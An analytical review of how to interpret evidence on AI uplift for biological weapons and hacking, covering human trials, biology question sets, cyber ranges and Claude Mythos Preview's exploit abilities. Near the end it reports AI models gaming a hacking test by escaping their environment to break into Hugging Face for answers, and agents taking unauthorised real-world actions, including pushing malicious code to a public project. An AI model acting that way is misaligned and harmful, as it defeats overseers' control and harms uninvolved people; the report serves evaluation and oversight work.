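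The laboratory trial had 77 people with models and 76 without. If 5% of people succeed without a model, groups of this size can reliably detect an increase only if at least about 19% succeed with one, nearly four times as many. If the model had really doubled the success rate to 10%, the trial would have had only about a 22% chance of finding a significant difference.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, a gap that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. Using the observed success rate and their own, slightly more lenient statistical test, Hong and colleagues calculated that the study had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73%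 chance of detecting a tripling.

Small studies can also overstate an effect. With 77 people per group and success rates near 5%, only a difference of about eight percentage points or more is statistically significant. If the true increase is five points, any study that detects it will overstate it by more than half. A striking result from a small trial is therefore good evidence that an effect exists, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

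A trial with 860 people in a laboratory for eight weeks would be extremely expensive, and every participant would learn something about making biological weapons, which is partly why OpenAI kept its study small. A study can gain statistical power without adding participants by recording partial progress as well as final success. Hong and colleagues did this and found that the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked. Combining the data from all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that the effect was positive. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it suggests a modest benefit.

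*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot, argues against pursuing statistical power at all. It argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies because nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer, and that these studies should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions are useful, and they showed researchers where the laboratory participants got stuck. But developers do make yes-or-no decisions about safeguards. A developer that says a model adds little risk is making a claim about the size of an effect, and a description of how eight or ten people worked cannot support that claim.

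### What "no significant difference" means

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect. They may be equally compatible with a large one, and the confidence interval shows how large. In the laboratory trial, the interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Multiplying it by 2.6 would take it from the control group's 6.6% to about 17%.

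For a safety claim, the upper end of the interval matters most, and a reader should compare it with the smallest uplift that would call for safeguards. Anthropic considered total uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable. The upper end of the trial's interval is just below that, so the trial provides some evidence against an effect that large, despite its low power. A developer worried about a doubling could not rule one out with the same data. Anthropic's figure was also for a whole attack, so a model that helped with planning and buying materials as well as laboratory work could exceed it even if its effect on each part was smaller.

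The RAND result is just as uncertain. The scores Mouton and colleagues published imply a 95% interval for the effect of using a model that runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, while the average plan written without one scored only 3.5. They correctly reported no significant difference, but they also wrote that their findings suggested models "do not substantially increase the risks". Their stronger evidence for this was that no plan, with or without a model, was good enough to work. That finding doesn't depend on comparing the groups, though it applies only to models from the summer of 2023.

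Developers still misread null results. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or another developer's model, Kimi K3. Reflection writes that the study "is not statistically significant" and mentions the small sample and an outlier, but concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

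That conclusion doesn't follow, because a comparison between two models can at best show whether one helps more than the other. To show that neither helps, Reflection would have needed a group with no model, or evidence that everyone's plans were hopeless. Its comparison does address how much danger Beam would add to a world that already has Kimi K3, which is a reasonable question. But with so few people, it could not rule out a substantial difference between the two models.

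### Why the two 2026 studies seem to disagree

The computer-based study found a large effect and the laboratory trial found no significant effect, although both gave participants largely the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The results conflict less than they appear to, because their intervals overlap slightly. Converted to odds, the laboratory trial's interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.0, and the interval from the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues runs from 2.63 to 6.87. The laboratory data therefore do not strictly exclude an effect at the low end of the computer-based study's range.

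The difference in tasks explains more of the gap between the two studies' results. In the computer-based study, participants often needed only a correct answer from the model. In the laboratory study, participants also had to choose the right materials, carry out each step properly and notice when something had gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

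Many people therefore attributed the null result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from experience. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and RAND, identified another cause. They reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had also seen signs of this. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

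Better models may not help much if hand skill is the barrier, but if bad advice was a large part of the problem, uplift should grow as the advice improves. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and warn against relying on inexperience for security. All of these writers work on biosecurity, and no one has yet shown in a trial that more accurate advice leads more novices to succeed. Still, their evidence makes it risky to treat the 2025 result as a permanent limit on what novices can do.

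### The delay problem

A human study takes so long that the models it tests may be outdated by the time the results are published. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6, and the analysis of what had gone wrong came nine months later. Participants also got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so the result describes a mixture of models rather than a single one.

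Delay weakens a null result more than a positive one. A newer and more capable model may give substantial help even if an old one gave little, so a developer that cites the laboratory trial in late 2026 can't treat its null result as proof of low risk. If the old model gave a lot of help, that is still a reason for concern about its successors, unless the developer can show that safeguards now block that help. A developer that stops running such trials because of the delay loses the only kind of evidence that tests whether people can act on a model's advice.

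Researchers can partly make up for the delay by putting the questions that participants asked in 2025 to a current model, which takes far less time than a new trial. If the answers are no better, the old result is still some evidence about the current model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the answers were much better, in which case the old result is only weak evidence.

### Flaws that hide uplift and flaws that inflate it

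| Design flaw | Effect on measured uplift | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help | Hides it | Mouton and colleagues; the students in the OpenAI study |
| The control group uses AI | Hides it | Four people in the trial by Hong and colleagues |
| Nearly everyone fails the task | Hides it | Hong and colleagues |
| Both groups receive the key resource | Hides it | One task set in Zhang and colleagues |
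| A strict correction when only one question matters | Hides it | OpenAI |
| The control group has little reason to try | Inflates it | Possible in Zhang and colleagues |
| The control group cannot ask anyone for help | Inflates it | Possible in Hong and colleagues |
| Graders reward longer answers | Inflates it | Possible in the OpenAI study |
| A reader picks out the most striking result | Inflates it | Marcus on one OpenAI task |

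The flaws in the three null results mostly hide uplift, so correcting them would probably have made the models look more helpful. The positive result has some flaws that inflate it, but they would have to be severe to explain a threefold rise in accuracy, and the models' high scores when working alone make a large effect plausible.

### Which results can support a claim of low risk

A null result supports a claim of low risk only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below a level of uplift that the developer set in advance. The model in the study must also have been at least as capable as the one the developer wants to release, with its refusals removed if attackers could remove them. And the participants must have been at least as skilled as the people the claim covers. Amazon's trial comes closest to this in its planning. But its criteria make a finding of immaterial uplift more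 likely, and the Bonferroni correction that Gupta and colleagues applied makes it more likely still. "No material uplift" in biology under those rules is less reassuring than it sounds, unless the confidence intervals also exclude an effect large enough to matter.

The RAND and OpenAI studies can't support any claim about a current model. The laboratory trial supports a narrow claim, that models from mid-2025 probably did not make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to complete a set of core laboratory tasks within eight weeks. That claim does not extend to models from late 2026 or to people who already know some biology. None of the four studies tested trained biologists using a model in a laboratory, so a developer that claims low risk from such users needs other evidence.

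## Checking what a biology benchmark score shows

Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly assess biological risk with question sets. In June 2025, Epoch AI analysed the biological evaluations of eight companies and found that automatically marked benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models now outscore human experts on most of these benchmarks. Developers could cite that as a reason to drop the tests, or critics as proof of danger. Readers need to know what the questions test to judge either claim.

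### What the questions ask

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, each with four possible answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. A public test could not include the most sensitive information, so the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to it, resembles it or forms one component of it. They also wanted to give researchers a way to measure whether they have succeeded in removing hazardous knowledge from models.

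The best-known test of troubleshooting protocols (laboratory instructions) is ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, a larger set of tests from the research organisation FutureHouse. The model has to identify errors planted in published protocols. The original is multiple-choice, but OpenAI uses its own version with open answers.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, has 322 questions, many about experiments that have gone wrong and some with images. For each question, the model must select all the correct statements from a list and no incorrect ones. SecureBio has since built three related tests, and the table gives the latest published scores for each.

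| Test | Subject | Recent score | Comparison with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology and chemistry) | Hazardous knowledge, mostly theory | Largely saturated since 2025 | Models well above |
| ProtocolQA | Planted errors in protocols | Largely saturated since 2025 | Models above |
| VCT | Practical virology | 57.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | Experts averaged 22.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory methods | 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Model above every expert tested |
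| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on pathogens of high concern | 65.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | GPT-5.6 Sol, at 66.5%, above every expert tested |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that few specialists have | 61.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | GPT-5.6 Sol, at 68%, above every expert tested |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Most of the scores for the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio often gave each expert only some of the questions on a test.

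### How the scoring shapes the number

On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%. If a model answers a fraction k of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 4. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored about 87% on WMDP and human experts scored about 60%. The formula implies that o1 answered about 83% of the questions without guessing and the experts about 47%.

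The VCT's scoring has the opposite effect and makes good performance look mediocre. Suppose a question lists five statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), which is close to GPT-6 Astra's score. On the same assumptions, the experts' 22.1% corresponds to judging about 74% of statements correctly, and guessing would score about 3%. GPT-6 Astra's score therefore doesn't mean that 42% of its advice is wrong, or that it knows two and a half times as much as a virologist.

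Refusals can distort a comparison between models. The GPT-6 Astra scores leave out any questions the model refused, which makes little difference if it refused only a few. But when SecureBio gave Claude Opus 4 the test on human pathogens, the model refused more than 90% of the questions, so its high score is based on a small and possibly unrepresentative set.

Developers also use "saturated" in two senses. It usually means that a test can no longer distinguish between models, but Anthropic's Claude 4 system card called the VCT saturated because models had passed the expert average. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Scores have since risen to 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra in September, so the test can still distinguish between models that have passed the expert average.

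### What lies between a high score and a weapon

Li and colleagues based their biology questions on the steps of an attack, from the idea through design, building and testing to release. A question set can test knowledge of many of these steps without testing whether anyone could carry them out.

| What an attacker needs | WMDP | ProtocolQA | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
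| Materials and a laboratory | Some facts | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hands-on skill | Not tested | Not tested | Advice about technique, but not the skill |
| Production | Some facts | Finding errors in written instructions | Diagnosing experiments that failed |
| Delivery | Some facts, mostly historical | Not tested | Not tested |

Sceptics see the main obstacles as hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, which is costly to equip and hard to acquire unnoticed. Epoch AI accepts that existing tests barely measure either, but thinks sceptics may exaggerate both. Expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

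A trained biologist with a laboratory may lack only the advice that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers. A developer that dismisses a high VCT score because the model can't do physical lab work is assuming that the attacker can't do it either.

There is some direct evidence that the missing steps matter for novices. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice the expert average on the VCT, but in Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with models of that generation did not complete significantly more of the core tasks than novices without them.

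A model that answers questions well may not exercise good judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but SecureBio's specialists worked with it and found that it still needed human input because its judgement was limited. They also found that it gave experts meaningful help with tasks that could serve harmful purposes.

### Recall, reading and the choice of questions

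Many critics say these benchmarks measure memory or reading comprehension. The objection is strongest against WMDP, whose questions Epoch AI compares to a science quiz. A model can do well by recalling textbooks or by recognising the right option among four, which Batalis points out is easier than producing the answer. ProtocolQA requires more reasoning, but Epoch AI doubts that its planted errors resemble the ones people make. An attacker could also avoid planted errors by looking up the correct protocol.

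SecureBio designed the VCT to avoid these weaknesses. The writers aimed for questions whose answers are not on the internet and focused on tacit knowledge. Troubleshooting is a plausible obstacle for an attacker because experiments often fail for reasons a beginner can't identify. Li and colleagues had also said that AI could increase the risk by helping with such bottlenecks. For two of its later tests, SecureBio asked expert panels which laboratory methods were essential and which pathogens were most worrying.

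This is a good answer to the charge that the tests measure only recall, but a weaker one to the charge that they are poor proxies, because experts can confirm that a question is relevant without knowing how much a correct answer would help an attacker. The writer of a VCT question also decides which details of the failed experiment to include, whereas a novice would have to notice those details and describe them to the model.

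SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts much of this criticism, describing the link between scores and potential harm as "poorly understood". It ranks benchmarks as stronger evidence than theoretical argument but weaker than large human trials. It compares benchmarks to test-tube studies in drug development, which are less realistic than clinical trials but cheap enough to repeat. On this view, critics who reject benchmarks altogether are demanding a quality of evidence that nobody can produce for every new model.

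*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), an independent review that draws on hundreds of papers, examines what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence. He treats the connection between scores and risk as unfinished work, but he praises the groups that build the tests and does not suggest abandoning testing. In an earlier post, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), he described the two human trials published that February as the most rigorous attempts yet to assess this risk empirically.

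### Why failing was informative and passing is not

Li and colleagues interpret WMDP scores much as Righetti interprets capability tests in general. A low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps.

An invented example shows how unequal the two results are. Suppose that evaluators think it 30% likely that a model could give an attacker serious help. A model that could do so would pass the test 95% of the time, but the test is now so easy for advanced models that one that couldn't would still pass 80% of the time. The two possible results change the estimate as follows:

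after a pass: (0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 34%

after a failure: (0.3 × 0.05) ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 10%

A failure cuts the developer's estimate of a model's risk by two-thirds, while a pass hardly changes it. When early models failed these tests, developers could easily argue that the models were safe, but they can't make that argument now that models pass. A developer is right to say that a high WMDP score doesn't prove danger, but it can't then claim that the risk is low. Its estimate is roughly where it was before the test, and it needs other evidence to lower it.

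Passing a harder test is more informative, because fewer harmless models would pass it. Epoch AI gave more weight to the VCT than to WMDP or LAB-Bench for this reason, though it was still wary of inferring real-world help from any question set. It concluded that the companies' evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but made the possibility hard to rule out. It therefore considered Anthropic largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

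### Which tests a developer can retire

Item response theory, a statistical method that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of the test-taker, can quantify the case for retiring a saturated test. In a standard version, the information a question provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A question that a model gets right 99% of the time provides about 1/25 as much information as one it gets right half the time.

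Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this method in a study for RAND, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They could no longer learn anything about new models from many of the benchmark tasks, but they still could from a group of hard tasks. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk.

An average score can hide progress on hard questions. Suppose a model correctly answers all 80 easy questions on a 100-question test and 4 of the 20 hard ones, while its successor answers the same 80 and 12 of the hard ones. The total rises only from 84% to 92%, which looks like a small gain near the ceiling, although the successor answers three times as many hard questions. A developer should check whether some questions are still useful before dropping a whole test as saturated.

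By this standard, developers can stop using WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA to make decisions about their most capable models. Peppin and colleagues' objection to relying on assessments that lack validity applies well to these two tests. Both can still be useful for testing small models, which may fail them, and WMDP remains useful for experiments on removing knowledge from models. Developers should keep the VCT and SecureBio's newer tests because they still distinguish between strong models, although it is no longer new for a model to outscore experts.

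A test may be retired even if it isn't saturated. OpenAI retired two tests of advanced biological design on which GPT-6 Astra had scored far below the levels of concern. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. The threshold was 30%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%. OpenAI discovered that a label in the test software had revealed to some earlier versions of the model how many answers were correct. A leak like that would normally raise a score, so it can't explain the zero. Picking one candidate at random would succeed 20% of the time, which suggests that the zero reflects how the model approached the task more than what it knew.

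The other test scored DNA designs using a separate AI model's predictions. OpenAI worried that a high score might eventually show only that its own model had learned to copy the other model's mistakes. It had prepared replacements before it began testing GPT-6 Astra, including one based on laboratory data. It also published the old results and its reasons for dropping the tests, which is good practice because readers can see what the company stopped measuring. Running the old and new tests on the same models, as SecureBio recommends, also keeps the record continuous.

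Outsiders can sometimes supply a score that a developer omits. SecureBio tests models from nine companies with the same procedure and publishes the results on a dashboard.

### The gap that retirement leaves

Without WMDP and ProtocolQA, developers who want to know whether a frontier model can help with known weapons have no cheap test that it is likely to fail. They must either run human trials or accept that the model may be dangerous and show that their safeguards work.

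The shortage of tests is more serious for novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold for these weapons, but called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no sign that Anthropic had added an automated test for this threshold since late May. It also estimated that on one such test, human participants had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. If so, the test may have understated the model's ability. Without better automated tests, the decision will still depend mainly on the judgement of a few experts.

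SecureBio proposes using human trials to find out which benchmarks to trust. If participants fail because a model overlooks a common laboratory mistake, evaluators can write questions about that mistake and test every later model on them. They could then check whether the models that answer better also help people more. Researchers would need several trials with different models to establish this, and so far SecureBio considers only Active Site's trial large enough.

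## Checking what a hacking test shows

Biology benchmarks are weak evidence of danger mainly because answering a question is different from working in a laboratory. Hacking tests have less of this problem because the model attacks software on a computer, as a real attacker would. The evaluator can also often see at once whether it got in. But the tests vary in how much of a real attack they include, and most leave out the people defending the system.

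### From puzzles to simulated networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles such as InterCode-CTF. Cybench, a harder set, contains 40 professional-level puzzles from four hacking competitions. AISI has its own collection, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could solve its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

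Each puzzle tests one skill, and the model can assume that there is a weakness to find. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began building its own simulated networks because puzzles were too simple and barely represented defenders who monitor their systems.

Other tests use flaws in real software. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, which means using it to make the program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes several tests of exploitation. In CyberGym, the model reads descriptions of 1,507 past flaws and tries to crash the program containing each one. It gets credit only if the same input doesn't also crash the repaired version. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit on a scale that ends with running any code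 the attacker chooses. The model gets information about the flaw in both tests, so neither shows whether it could have found the flaw itself.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

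| Test | What the model must do | What the test leaves out | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve separate puzzles | Long attacks, defenders, doubt about whether a flaw exists | Essentially saturated |
| CyberGym | Crash programs using known flaws | Finding the flaw, reaching the target, defenders | Essentially saturated |
| ExploitBench | Take control of a program using known flaws | Finding the flaw, reaching the target, defenders | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |
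| The Last Ones | Take over a weakly defended network | Getting in from outside, active defenders, any penalty for setting off alerts | 3 of 10 attempts (Mythos Preview, April) |
| Zero Energy | Break into a hardened network | Real consequences of being caught | 12 of 12 attempts (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

All of these tests also give the model a clear goal. A criminal has to decide which company is worth attacking and which of its thousands of files are worth stealing, and most of what they look at will be useless.

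### How much the missing defenders matter

AISI acknowledged that it could not tell from The Last Ones whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. As a hypothetical example, suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The chance of getting through all of them would be 0.95³², or about 19%, so the model's success rate would fall from 30% to about 6%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall to about 22%.

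Leaving defenders out of a hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while poor elicitation has the opposite effect. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attacking agents succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time when an automated defender was changing the network's rules against them. The company sells this kind of defence, so its figures need independent confirmation, but it is plausible that defenders lower the success rate.

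The correction matters less for an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into. With a 6% chance per company, someone who attacked 50 similar companies would have about a 95% chance of getting into at least one. Being caught also has few consequences for an attacker who is abroad and has the software do the work.

AISI answered part of the criticism by building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the work took five months. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

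AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. But every run was against the same network, so that figure can't be applied to hardened networks in general. The result is still strong evidence that the capability exists, because the models found routes AISI had not put there. AISI said it supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached the "Critical" level for hacking.

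### Tests that last only months

In June 2026, Epoch AI could still use ExploitBench to tell the strongest models apart. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on it, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, has said his company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

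Replacement tests take a long time to build compared with how quickly models improve. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, if evaluators take five months to build a range, models can handle tasks twice as long by the time it is finished.

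A test can also be saturated at a score well below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws, but estimates that only 60–70% of them can be exploited in the required way. A model that scored 60% would be near the highest possible score, even though it would seem to have much room to improve.

Models still scored well below 100% on some hacking tests in the autumn of 2026. The security company Irregular runs one called FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels are rough. On CyScenarioBench, where the model must plan a whole attack and recover from setbacks, GPT-6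 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can therefore stop using Cybench and still measure hacking ability, but it has to keep finding harder tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview: exploiting flaws and finding them

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Outsiders could check little of the evidence, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing their details would have helped attackers.

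Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most worried by the model's ability to turn individual flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same on many tests. Epoch AI examined the public evidence and assessed exploiting vulnerabilities separately from finding them. For exploiting, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

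The critics had missed this gap for two reasons. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum, so a large difference in ability produced only a small difference in score.

Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws, because no unsaturated benchmark measured this ability. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits for its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on using them to search.

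The cleanest test would give an old model and a new one the same budget and the same code. The Firefox browser's record of security fixes comes closer to this than the overall count does. According to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. They fixed about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they used Claude Opus 4.6 with an automated search system. In April they fixed 423, more than 200 of which were found by the same system with Mythos Preview. Both the system and the new model seem to have made a large difference, although the amount spent on searching may have changed too.

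Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them less in finding flaws than in avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

Others disagree. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes finding unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* agrees with the sceptics about most hacking skills but argues that they are wrong, or at least overreaching, about finding and exploiting flaws.

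Anthropic's decision to restrict the model did not depend on settling this dispute. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out that most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet fixed. An attacker can study a published fix to work out what was wrong. Mythos Preview produced working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. It also produced eight exploits for flaws in the core of an operating system, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Companies often need longer than that to test an update and schedule the downtime to install it. Even a model that was no better than its predecessors at finding flaws could therefore have made attacks much easier.

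### Attackers and defenders outside the tests

Defenders benefited quickly from these models. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually finds 5 to 10 flaws a month in its own products, but found 75 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for faults in a copy of its research platform, and fixed several real ones that the models found.

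Evidence of misuse was slower to appear. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that in September 2026, months after the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform hacking, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still the case when the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

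Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) describes attackers using agent software built for authorised security testing. These agents were fast, cheap and persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. They were also noisy and so easy to detect. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

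The NCSC's account supports one criticism of hacking tests, which is that a range without alerts leaves out the noise that helps real defenders detect attacks. But it doesn't prove that the tests exaggerate the danger, because most of these attackers were not using the highest-scoring models. They used cheap models that anyone can download, or bought access from illegal resellers. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, defenders can use tests of the best closed models to see several months ahead what attackers will be able to download.

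Low misuse can also mean that safeguards are working. A developer that cites the lack of attacks as evidence of low capability is confusing the model's capability with people's access to it.

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by a co-author of Epoch AI's review, argues that finding flaws will eventually help defenders more, because they can fix what they find, but expects a difficult period in 2026 and 2027 while fixes are slow to reach users. The post expects exploiting flaws to favour attackers, with one exception. Readers therefore need separate results for finding flaws and exploiting them, because a single hacking score would hide the difference.

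### When tests reached real systems

Critics have asked for more realistic hacking tests, and evaluators have tried to provide them. In the summer of 2026, several of these tests affected people and companies that were not part of them.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had left their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the test. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in public products. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

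AISI discovered a separate incident a week later and disclosed it in August. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that harm had sometimes been narrowly avoided.

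AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, so they had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules.

The incidents are evidence about capability too. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but it was involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. A more capable unreleased model also took part, so nobody can say how far GPT-5.6 Sol would have got alone. Still, the episode suggests that failing one hard range doesn't prove a model can't break into a real company. The models got in by basic means in most of that summer's incidents, which also involved models from Google and Meta.

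### Whether hazard justifies testing less

After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised to make three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reported that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

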